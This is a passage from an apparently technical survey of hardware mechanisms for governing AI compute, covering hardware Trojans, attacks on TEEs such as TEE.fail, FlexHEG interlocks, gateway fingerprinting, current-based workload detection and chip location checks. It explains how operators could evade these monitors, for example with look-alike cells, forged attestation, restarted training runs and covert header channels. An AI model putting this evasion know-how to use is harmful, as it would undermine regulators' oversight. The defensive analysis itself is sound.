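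Designers can prevent this attack by leaving the look-alike cells out of their designs. For the 28 nm Ibex, excluding the nine cell types with identical patterns increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. This defense works only if someone examines the cell library before the chip goes to the factory.

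The defence also assumes that the attacker can only swap cells from the library. Dorschel's team assumed this because it thinks no practical defence exists against a factory that can change anything.

### Other ways to look for Trojans

Besides microscopy from the back, chips can be inspected with X-ray tomography or infrared light. X-ray tomography does not destroy the chip, but at sufficient resolution it has so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared light passes through silicon and is much cheaper to use, but it cannot show such fine detail.

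Inspectors can also compare a chip's power use with that of a reference chip, but they must know that the reference is clean. Even then, a small inactive Trojan may change the power use by less than the normal variation between chips.

Designers can try to make a layout harder to attack. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) describes a tool that measures how hard it is for a factory to add a Trojan to security-critical parts of a layout. Tests on more than 60 layouts of three open-source cores showed that every defence available at the time left the design open to attack, and some had no effect.

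A Trojan can also enter before manufacture, for example inside a circuit block bought from another company. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) describes software that looks for such Trojans in the netlist. The software converts the netlist into a graph of simple gates, learns which connection patterns are common in it, and ranks gates by how unusual their surroundings are. It handled designs with up to 9.87 million nodes and needed no Trojan-free copy for comparison. But an engineer can use the ranking only to decide where to look first, and the method does not cover changes to the layout or the transistors.

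Popryho and colleagues note that formal verification can find Trojans without a reference chip only if the specification describes everything the circuit is allowed to do. The functional proof of CHERIoT-Ibex would rule out a Trojan in the RTL that made an extra memory write during normal operation, but not one that worked only in debug mode or leaked a key through timing, because the proof does not cover debug mode or timing.

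### How many chips to inspect

Since microscopy destroys the chip, a regulator can inspect only a sample. If a fraction p of all chips contains a Trojan and the regulator picks k chips at random from a large batch, the chance that at least one of them has the Trojan is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses this formula for checks on data records, but it works equally well for chips. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 guarantee processors and 1% of them have a Trojan. A sample of 50 would have a 39% chance of including at least one altered chip, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance.

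The inspector also has to recognise the Trojan. If each inspection of an altered chip succeeds with probability q, the chance of detection falls to

1 − (1 − pq)^k.

The blue team found half of the replaced cells at 28 nm. At that rate (q = 0.5), the sample of 300 would have a 78% chance of exposing the Trojan. If the attacker used only look-alike cells, q would be zero, and the regulator would find nothing even by inspecting every chip in the batch. Designing the chip with cells that inspectors can tell apart can therefore matter more than enlarging the sample.

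Sampling works best against an attacker who needs many altered chips. If only one chip in 10,000 has a Trojan, which may be enough to steal a model, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Imaging 300 chips at 36 hours each would also keep one microscope busy for 450 days.

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses the chips at random after the factory has made them. A manufacturer that knew which chips would go to inspectors could make only those correctly. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a cryptography workshop, assumes that several parties need convincing and points out that the manufacturer and the buyer may be working together. Tests on a sample that the buyer chose would then not convince the other parties. In a treaty between rival states, each side would want to draw its own sample and know that nobody had swapped the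 remaining chips before installation.

### Combining the methods

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reviews ways to verify chips from design through manufacture and concludes that no single one gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues say this conclusion concerns protection against a highly capable adversary. They list three of the attacks the report considers: malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers, dopant-level Trojans, and swapping the silicon inside a chip's package. A software update cannot repair a chip after any of these attacks.

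The experiments support the conclusion, because each type of check has a different gap.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the netlist | Unusual connections added during design | Anything changed at the factory |
| Functional tests | Changes that affect the tested behaviour | Trojans that wait for a rare trigger |
| Power measurements | Unusual power use | Small changes, or any change if the reference chip is also altered |
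| Microscopy from the back | Added cells and most replaced cells | Look-alike cells, dopant changes and chips outside the sample |
| Dopant-sensitive microscopy | Dopant changes | Chips outside the sample |

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. They also suggest neutral organisations to do the checks, and ways for manufacturers to share data without revealing trade secrets. In the FlexHEG design, the guarantee processor would be an obvious candidate for the strictest checks, because a single Trojan in it could undo every rule it enforces.

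Dorschel's team recommends that designers start with signed layout files, strict access controls and a record of every change, since these make tampering harder. Designers should then exclude look-alike cells and run electrical tests, both of which are cheap. The team would add microscopy where a design needs more assurance, and dopant-sensitive images only where the extra cost is justified.

Another approach is to check a chip's results instead of its structure. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) proposed that a fast, untrusted chip should produce a mathematical proof with each result, which a slower, trusted chip would verify. A Trojan that changed a result would then make the proof fail. But the regulator would still need one trustworthy chip, and the fast chip could leak secrets while producing correct results. Cankaya's team tries to avoid needing a jointly trusted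 processor by letting each side monitor the data traffic with its own equipment. FPGAs also offer a partial defence, because the factory does not know in advance where the owner will place the logic.

### Faults in a correct signature check

An attacker can make a chip misbehave even if the factory built the circuit exactly as designed. A brief disturbance, such as a change in the supply voltage, can flip a bit or make a processor skip an instruction. Secure boot is an attractive target because so much depends on a single decision, whether to run the next program. A fault at that moment can make the processor run the program even after the boot code has correctly found the program's signature invalid. This breaks the assumption that the hardware carries out every instruction as the ISA specifies.

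SemiWiki's *Semiconductor Hardware Security Assurance* lists repeated checks, duplicated circuits and sensors for sudden disturbances among the usual defences. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a single check and an attacker can make one attempt per second, the attacker succeeds after about 17 minutes on average. With two checks and independent faults, only one attempt in a million gets past both, and the average rises to about 12 days. Real faults may not be independent, because one disturbance can affect both checks. A device that refuses to start after a set number of failed attempts would give better protection, provided the attacker could not reset the count.

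Designers can also include some faults in a formal proof. In the key lock, suppose two bits, L₁ and L₂, record whether the lock is closed. A write is possible only if both are 0. At every tick without a reset, both become 1 if either was 1 or if s = 1. Suppose also that an attacker can flip at most one of the bits before each tick. If the lock is closed, at least one bit is still 1 after the flip, so the lock blocks the write and sets both bits back to 1. By induction, the lock stays closed until a reset.

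This theorem is stronger than the original, but it covers only the faults that the model includes. An attacker who flipped both bits at once could open the lock, and one who flipped a bit of K would change the key without opening the lock. Somebody has to test the real chip to find out which faults an attacker can cause.

### Physical attacks on commercial TEEs

Trusted execution environments in servers encrypt the data they send to memory, because the memory chips are outside the processor and an attacker with physical access to the machine could intercept the signals. In 2025, several groups showed that this encryption does not protect against such an attacker by placing small devices called interposers between the processor and its memory.

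With Battering RAM, one of these attacks, a dishonest cloud provider or an insider with limited physical access could defeat attestation and put backdoors into protected workloads, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix the problem.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended this kind of attack to servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, they could sign false statements about any machine.

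They also ran GPU workloads without any protection and still passed the attestation check for Nvidia's confidential computing, by presenting an attestation from a different computer. This is the most worrying result for a regulator, because an operator could use the same approach to report approved software on a protected machine while running something else. The attack works even if the processor executes every instruction correctly, so a proof of functional correctness could not have prevented it.

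The failed assumption was that the data-centre operator would keep attackers away from the hardware. Intel and AMD rely on this in their designs, but many customers use these environments precisely because they do not want to trust the operator. The manufacturers had also given up some protections in their memory encryption so that it could cover more memory. An earlier Intel version for personal computers protected up to 512 MB and could detect altered or replayed data. The server version protects up to 1 TB but lacks those checks.

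Intel, AMD and Arm all consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason for not planning any mitigation, as does AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for an earlier attack. Intel has also urged customers to protect their machines physically.

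AMD does sometimes fix flaws outside its declared scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack on its security processor that also requires physical access. The flaw was in firmware, so AMD could fix it with updates, which it released in December 2025. The memory encryption is part of the silicon, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the encryption on existing processors. They expect the attacks on it to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

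Some services have responded by checking that a machine is in a known, secure data centre, or by accepting only processors on an approved list. These checks help a customer who trusts the data centre's owner and worries about impostors, but they do little for a regulator whose main concern is the owner.

### Tamper-resistant enclosures

An enclosure around the processor and its memory could stop an operator from attaching an interposer, or at least reveal the attempt. Devices that hold cryptographic keys for banks and certificate authorities already use such protection, and laboratories test them against FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. The standard has four levels. From level 2 up, a module must show signs of physical tampering. Level 3 adds circuits that erase secret keys when somebody opens a cover. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction,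 and protection against induced faults.

A rating is evidence that one product passed a defined set of tests. The factory may still have made some units incorrectly, and a well-funded state might defeat the enclosure with methods the laboratory did not try. The rating also covers only what is inside the module's boundary, so a level 4 module next to an ordinary server could keep its keys safe while somebody tampered with the server's memory. FlexHEG would need an enclosure around a complete accelerator, which is larger and much hotter than a typical key-storage device.

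Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to make tampering impossible as long as inspectors can reliably detect it, as with the seals and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. This is a reasonable standard for a limit on total computation, because if inspections are frequent, a regulator who finds a broken seal can act before the operator has gained much. Model weights and attestation keys need stronger protection, because a thief who copies them still has the copy after an inspector finds the broken seal. The enclosure has to erase these secrets before anyone can reach them.

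## Design studies for governing AI computing hardware

Researchers have proposed two ways to turn gates, enclosures and verified processors into a complete governance system. FlexHEG puts each accelerator in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, which can check or stop work as it happens. The Secure Gateway Device records fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a data centre so that inspectors can check the work later, and it contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Both are still largely proposals. Measuring the current an accelerator draws is much simpler and has better experimental evidence so far, though only from small tests.

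### Four ways to add FlexHEG to an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a full FlexHEG system and compare four ways to build it. Among other things, the system must have access to the accelerator's data, keep accurate time, resist physical attack and fit standard server racks. They would like it to add only 1–2% to costs, but think 5% might be tolerable if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from leaders. They also want it ready for large-scale use by 2027.

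| Option | What changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | The manufacturer builds the guarantee processor into the accelerator's chip or circuit board | Attackers find it hard to alter signals that stay inside a chip | It takes years and does nothing for existing accelerators |
| Retrofitted | Engineers add a device to a finished accelerator or replace a part such as its network card | Other companies can build it | Attackers can separate it from the accelerator more easily |
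| Firmware | The manufacturer reprograms control processors already in the accelerator | It needs no new hardware | The chips are closed, and a voltage pulse may defeat secure boot |
| Software | The operator runs checking software in a TEE | It is the fastest to introduce | It can record what ran but cannot stop the operator from running something else |

Integrated hardware would displace older accelerators in frontier AI development an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. Changing all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, which is a rough guess. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old ones uncompetitive, based on Epoch AI's data on installed Nvidia chips. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the displacement would be complete between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. It would take longer if growth in computing power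 slowed, because old chips would stay useful for longer. Ansari cites a separate estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running during this period with few or no guarantees.

Firmware-based controls could be deployed much sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a scheme in which an accelerator works only while its licence is regularly renewed. It estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they can verify firmware, reject old versions and store data securely, as the H100 apparently can. The scheme remains vulnerable to physical attack.

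Petrie and Aarne think that software in a TEE may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. The TEE.fail attack has since weakened this argument, because it used cheap equipment to pass off one machine's attestation as another's.

### The interlock

For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. The guarantee processor reads or controls this traffic. It can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the manufacturer does not have to reveal how the accelerator works.

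The interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. To form a cluster, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the permitted receivers, creates a random session key and sends it to them encrypted. Other accelerators cannot read the data, so a rule could limit a training run to a fixed set of accelerators. Each sender saves work by using one session key for all its receivers, but an attacker who broke into one guarantee processor could then read and forge messages from every accelerator that sends data to it.

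The closer the interlock is to the accelerator's chip, the more data it must handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators and 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting a byte takes about 75 operations, so encrypting this traffic would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the H100's own, respectively.

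This is one reason they favour the network card, which other companies can also replace. But a network card handles only the traffic that leaves the server, so the enclosure would have to contain the direct links between accelerators and the host processor that sends them instructions, or the designers would need another way to monitor them. The card can also read the accelerator's memory, though Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake those readings as they pass through other components.

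### Counting operations across many accelerators

A limit on the computation used to train a model requires a count that covers the whole cluster. Adding up each accelerator's total can count the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The data now depends on 3,000 operations, but if A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000.

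Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that has contributed to its data. It attaches the log to everything it sends. When data arrives with a log M, the receiver updates each entry in its own log L by the rule

L[j] ← max(L[j], M[j]) for every accelerator j.

The total is the sum of the entries. The table continues the example with 500 further operations on A.

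| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends data to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A performs 500 more operations | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

A's data now carries a total of 3,500, which is correct.

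We can prove by induction that L[j] is always at least the number of j's operations that could have affected the data on the accelerator that keeps the log. At the start, the operator switches the accelerator off long enough to clear its memory, so there is no data and every entry is zero. Each local operation raises the accelerator's own entry by one. When new data arrives, the result can depend on anything that affected the old data or the new. Since j performs its operations in order, the larger of the two counts for j covers both, so the bound still holds.

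The log is small enough to send. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so the log for a cluster of a million accelerators is about 30 megabytes, while accelerators typically exchange gigabytes of data.

The proof assumes that each interlock counts its own accelerator's operations correctly. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking this count from performance counters, the accelerator's program code or its power use, but an operator might be able to falsify any of these. The count also omits work that affected the final result but whose output was discarded without being sent. For example, an accelerator might generate 100 pieces of training text and send only the best one.

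Operators could also disguise earlier training as data from outside the cluster. If the limit is 10^26 operations, an operator could stop just below it, export the half-trained model and load it again as "training data" for a new run. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data and approve its hash, or the interlock could refuse any data whose hash is less than three months old. Under the three-month rule, reaching 10^27 operations would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and arrive at 30 months.

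### Who can change the rules

Rules for AI will need updates, and control over those updates gives control over the accelerators. Under FlexHEG, the guarantee processor would accept new firmware only if at least k of n listed parties had signed it. The processor would hash the firmware and count the valid signatures, ignoring unknown or repeated signers. With n = 5 and k = 3, changing the rules takes three parties, and any three can block a change. According to Petrie and colleagues, the power to set rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

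An update could also change the list of signers. If three of five signatures were enough for every change, three signers could remove the other two. Petrie and Aarne allow different thresholds for different kinds of update, and changes to the list would need a high threshold.

An operator could avoid a new rule by not installing it. Each accelerator would therefore need a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest acceptable firmware version, and it would stop working without one. With three-month licences, operators could ignore a new rule for up to three months. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad (David Dalrymple, who developed the original concept) suggests updates as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. A data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, could deliver these updates without letting secrets leak out through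 the same link.

Frequent compulsory updates could alarm chip owners, who might fear that future rules would make their hardware useless. One proposed remedy is a permanent fallback, such as a limit on cluster size, that owners could always choose instead of newer rules. But nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback without the owners' cooperation.

### What a proof about the guarantee processor would cover

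Several parts of FlexHEG are well suited to formal verification. Engineers could prove that the firmware follows the log rule for all inputs and never accepts an update with fewer than k valid signatures. They could then connect these proofs to one about the processor, as other teams have done for small signing devices. Davidad also wants owners to be sure that no future update could turn the device into a tool for covert surveillance. Because the firmware will change, that proof would have to show that the circuit stops certain data from getting out, whatever firmware it runs.

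The guarantee processor may be too large for existing formal verification methods. Petrie and Aarne want it to repeat a random sample of the accelerator's work to check that the accelerator computed what the operator declared. Ideally, it could keep up with one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which requires far more arithmetic than a core like CHERIoT-Ibex can do. A practical design might combine a small verified core with separate circuits for arithmetic and encryption, which would need their own proofs.

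Even a complete proof would have to assume that:

- the measurements from the accelerator, which remains a closed chip, are correct;
- the clock is accurate, since an operator who slowed it down could make a licence last longer;
- the factory built the proved circuit, and the enclosure keeps attackers away from it;
- the parties keep their signing keys safe.

The proof also would not show that limiting operations is a good way to limit risk. Davidad argues that defenders can in principle eliminate all exploitable software bugs, but calls protecting hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack "less clearly possible".

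Published prototypes are far from the full design. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described work on a proof of concept made from ordinary parts for under $5,000 per unit, which was not intended to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype could take detailed power measurements, but a year later Ansari still listed FlexHEG among the mechanisms without working prototypes. The ccAI controller is similar in some ways, but its designers built it to protect cloud customers.

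Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, and that the guarantee processor alone would take 10 to 40 person-years. If the design is easy to fit to existing machines, deployment could follow within two to four years. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security or on the complexity of the rules.

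### A gateway without a jointly trusted processor

FlexHEG requires rival states to trust the same chip. Cankaya and colleagues proposed the Secure Gateway Device in June 2026 to try to avoid this. It sits between a data centre's network and the outside world, hashes the data that passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the data.

Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the operator sends the matching data to a separate facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the result has the same hash. If the operator had sent out the results of undeclared work, no declared job would produce their hash.

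Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the other 40 go into the next hash. To answer a challenge about the first hash, the operator supplies both prompts and answers and shows where the hash ends.

Hashes can reveal data if they cover too little of it. A language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so an inspector could hash every possible one-token packet and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting about ten tokens in each packet or computing each hash over many packets.

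The operator also needs to know that the device sends the inspector only hashes. A passive optical splitter on the outgoing fibre, which has no processor that anyone could reprogram, gives each side a copy of the light. The operator compares each hash with its own calculation. Optical isolators prevent the operator from interfering with the inspector's copy. The operator controls a stage that sends the hashes at regular intervals, so that the device cannot signal to the inspector through their timing. The inspector uses another splitter to check that this stage has not changed the hashes.

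The operator could also smuggle out information in packet headers, because the sender is free to choose some of their fields. If it used port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1, a thousand connections per second would carry about 10 megabytes a day. The device therefore replaces such fields with random values. But if either side chose those values, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides generate them together by a "coin flip":

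1. The operator chooses some bits, say 0110, and the inspector chooses others, say 1011.
2. Each side sends a commitment, which fixes its choice without revealing it.
3. Both reveal their bits and combine them with XOR, which here gives 1101.

The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random. Without the commitments, the side that revealed last could choose its bits to get any result it wanted.

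The inspector can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false and the sample contains k records, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula that applies to samples of chips. For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this chance is about 96%, regardless of how many records there are in total. It falls sharply when p is smaller. If only 0.01% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would find one only 27% of the time, and the inspector would need about 32,000 checks to reach 96%. The method is therefore much better at exposing a large hidden operation than a single stolen result.

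Some information could still leak out, mainly through small variations in the AI model's outputs that the repeated computation cannot rule out.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator with 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. They estimate that the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

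So far, the researchers have run only a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, probably with FPGAs. Others have already built most of the individual parts, including devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second.

A proof about the gateway's circuits would matter less than one about a guarantee processor, because each side checks the other's components as they run. Both sides would still need confidence in the facility that repeats the computations, which receives the operator's secret data. The gateway cannot stop a forbidden job, and it works only if it is the data centre's sole connection to the outside world, so inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and transmitters.

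### Checking declared work from electrical current

An inspector can get evidence from an accelerator's electricity use without relying on the accelerator's own reports or seeing its data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current-sensing coil around a supply cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity.

Kimpson assumed that the operator must declare all its work. A statistical model learned what the current looked like during the declared activities, which were reading prompts, generating tokens and waiting idle. Its data included no examples of AI training. The model flagged any five-second period that looked different, and a monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive periods were flagged.

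It nevertheless flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, such as by alternating it with inference or running both at once. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the accelerator was idle for nearly all of that time and generated tokens for less than half an hour, so the test is weak evidence of how often normal use would cause false alarms.

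The method depends on honest recordings of the declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 five-second periods. Adding 18 periods (90 seconds) of training stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training, and no alarm revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible.

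Earlier studies trained their detection software on labelled examples of AI training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy with measurements of electrical current, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with data reported by the accelerators themselves. Against one disguised form of fine-tuning, Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%, though an extra test raised it to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's fell to 43%. Kimpson did not test this disguise or an operator who adapts to the monitor.

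The experiment used one accelerator and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. If 100,000 accelerators each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour. An alarm also shows only that the work differed from the declaration, so inspectors would need other evidence to find out what happened. Current measurements may be most useful as a check on other records, such as the operation count from a guarantee processor.

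### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms by reviewing the literature up to early 2026. Some have more than one rating because their versions are at different stages.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, rough monitoring of power use, on-site inspections, export controls |
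| Near-term | Engineers still have work to do, but no basic research | Chip registries, software that estimates a chip's location, attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Requires R&D | The idea is plausible but has no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, FlexHEG, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Nobody has a clear plan for building it | Training runs that several states must approve cryptographically, limits on networking built into chips |

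The mechanisms ready today mostly rely on records, inspections and legal powers. The ones an international treaty would need most are the least mature. This matters because governments can require new hardware through the few companies that make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that opportunity to shrink.

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and newer experiments have made parts of them out of date. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, but Kimpson has since measured one for a single accelerator. WADJET is a working prototype of hardware enforcement, though only for a small accelerator.

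### Three ways to meter computation on a chip

Ansari compares three designs for measuring how much computation an accelerator performs. The first uses the performance counters already in chips like the H100, and is the cheapest but also the easiest to cheat. The second, FlexHEG's guarantee processor, is easier to protect because it sits inside one enclosure, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. The third spreads thousands of small licensing blocks across the chip. Ansari suggests existing counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

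*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the licensing blocks in detail. Each block performs a small but essential task, such as addition or routing data, and stores a usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops working, so the licences act as both a meter and an off-switch. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as a system of paid licences that unlock functions on Intel's chips.

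To prevent an operator from using a licence twice, the block generates a random 128-bit number for each request, and the authority signs a licence for that number only. A million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, would use about 3.65 × 10^13 licences in five years at two licences per block per day. The chance that a new number matched any of those already used would be about 1 in 10^25.

Each block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic they control, and a voltage pulse that defeats one block may not defeat the others.

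Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against side channels and induced faults. Side channels matter little for Petrie's main design, because its blocks store only a public key and have no secret to leak, but they are a concern for an alternative version with secret keys. Protection against faults would make either version larger.

Formal verification suits this design better than FlexHEG in one respect, since one proof about a small circuit would apply to every copy. Someone would still have to check that no useful computation can bypass the blocks. Because the blocks are identical, a flaw in the signature check could also unlock all 10,000 at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, some with different cryptography and some with none.

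## What correct hardware can establish about AI training and inference

A proof that a processor obeys its ISA covers every program the processor could run, including harmful ones. Correct hardware can support claims about where a chip is, which job it ran and how many operations the job took, but each of these claims also needs evidence from outside the processor. Correct hardware provides the least support for claims that a model is safe, because nobody has written a specification of safe behaviour that a verification tool could check.

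### The same instructions for any model

Suppose a developer trains a chemistry assistant, and someone else fine-tunes a copy (trains it a little further) to help people make weapons. The two models have the same layers and matrix sizes, so the accelerator performs the same multiplications and additions to produce one token from either model, but on different numbers. Functional correctness requires the right result for all numbers, so a processor that blocked multiplications with the second model's weights would violate its specification.

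Attestation can at least tell the models apart. The hardware could sign a statement that program P ran with weights W on input x and gave output y, identifying each by its hash. If the hardware is correct and its key is safe, the regulator learns that

y = P(W, x).

As with code, a hash identifies a model but does not show whether it is dangerous. The table lists four rules a regulator might want to enforce, from the least to the most ambitious.

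| Rule | What the hardware can report | What the regulator also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is in an approved place | Its signed reply arrived within a certain time | A key that nobody can copy, trusted servers nearby and a record of where each chip belongs |
| This job was authorised | The job matches an unused approval | An authority that can judge jobs, and checks on the data they use |
| Training stayed below a limit | A count of operations | A count of work done elsewhere, and a reason to think the limit still picks out risky models |
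| The model has a stated safety property | A certain test ran on a certain model and gave a certain score | Evidence that the score predicts what the model will do in use |

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is the rule closest to becoming law. The leading technical method is a ping, in which a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, and the signal has to make a round trip, so a reply after t milliseconds means the key is at most 150 × t km away. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 8 ms, the key is within 1,200 km. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would need at least 30 ms. An operator can delay a chip's replies to make it seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

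However, the ping locates the key rather than the chip. Anyone who copied the key could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the pings while the chip worked in Beijing. The TEE.fail attack showed this is a realistic worry. Location checks therefore depend more on protecting the key than on the chip executing instructions correctly.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, favours pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with the report's co-author Jacob Feldgoise, says the team assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections passed, while GPS, video inspections and inventory software were not secure enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, pings always found at least as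 many diverted chips per dollar as inspections.

CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first and making one body responsible for knowing where every chip belongs. Nobody knows how much smuggling there is, so it is hard to say how much the checks would prevent. Tavenner quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

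### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* would make such checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips from the United States. The first Senate version (Cotton, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips. It also ordered a study of ways to verify workloads and to change how illegally acquired chips function.

The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill in June 2026 is looser. It gives the department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be any of the following:

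- periodic audits where the chips are installed;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
- pings that use secure software or firmware;
- another method that gives the department "significant confidence".

The June text does not direct the department to require off-switches, geofencing (restricting where a chip will work) or changes to hardware. It no longer lists workload verification as a subject for study, and it exempts chips inside the United States. An exporter might therefore comply without any new root of trust.

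The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill that would require businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) described Congress as on track to pass the measures within days, but they were not yet law, and the final wording may differ from Huizenga's.

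The Congressional Budget Office expects the export-control agency to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031 (CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026)). This figure excludes what chip companies would spend on the mechanisms.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, opposed the bill in early March. It called the on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that a mandate could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). Trade groups have also pointed out that many data centres have little or no internet connection, so their chips could not answer pings.

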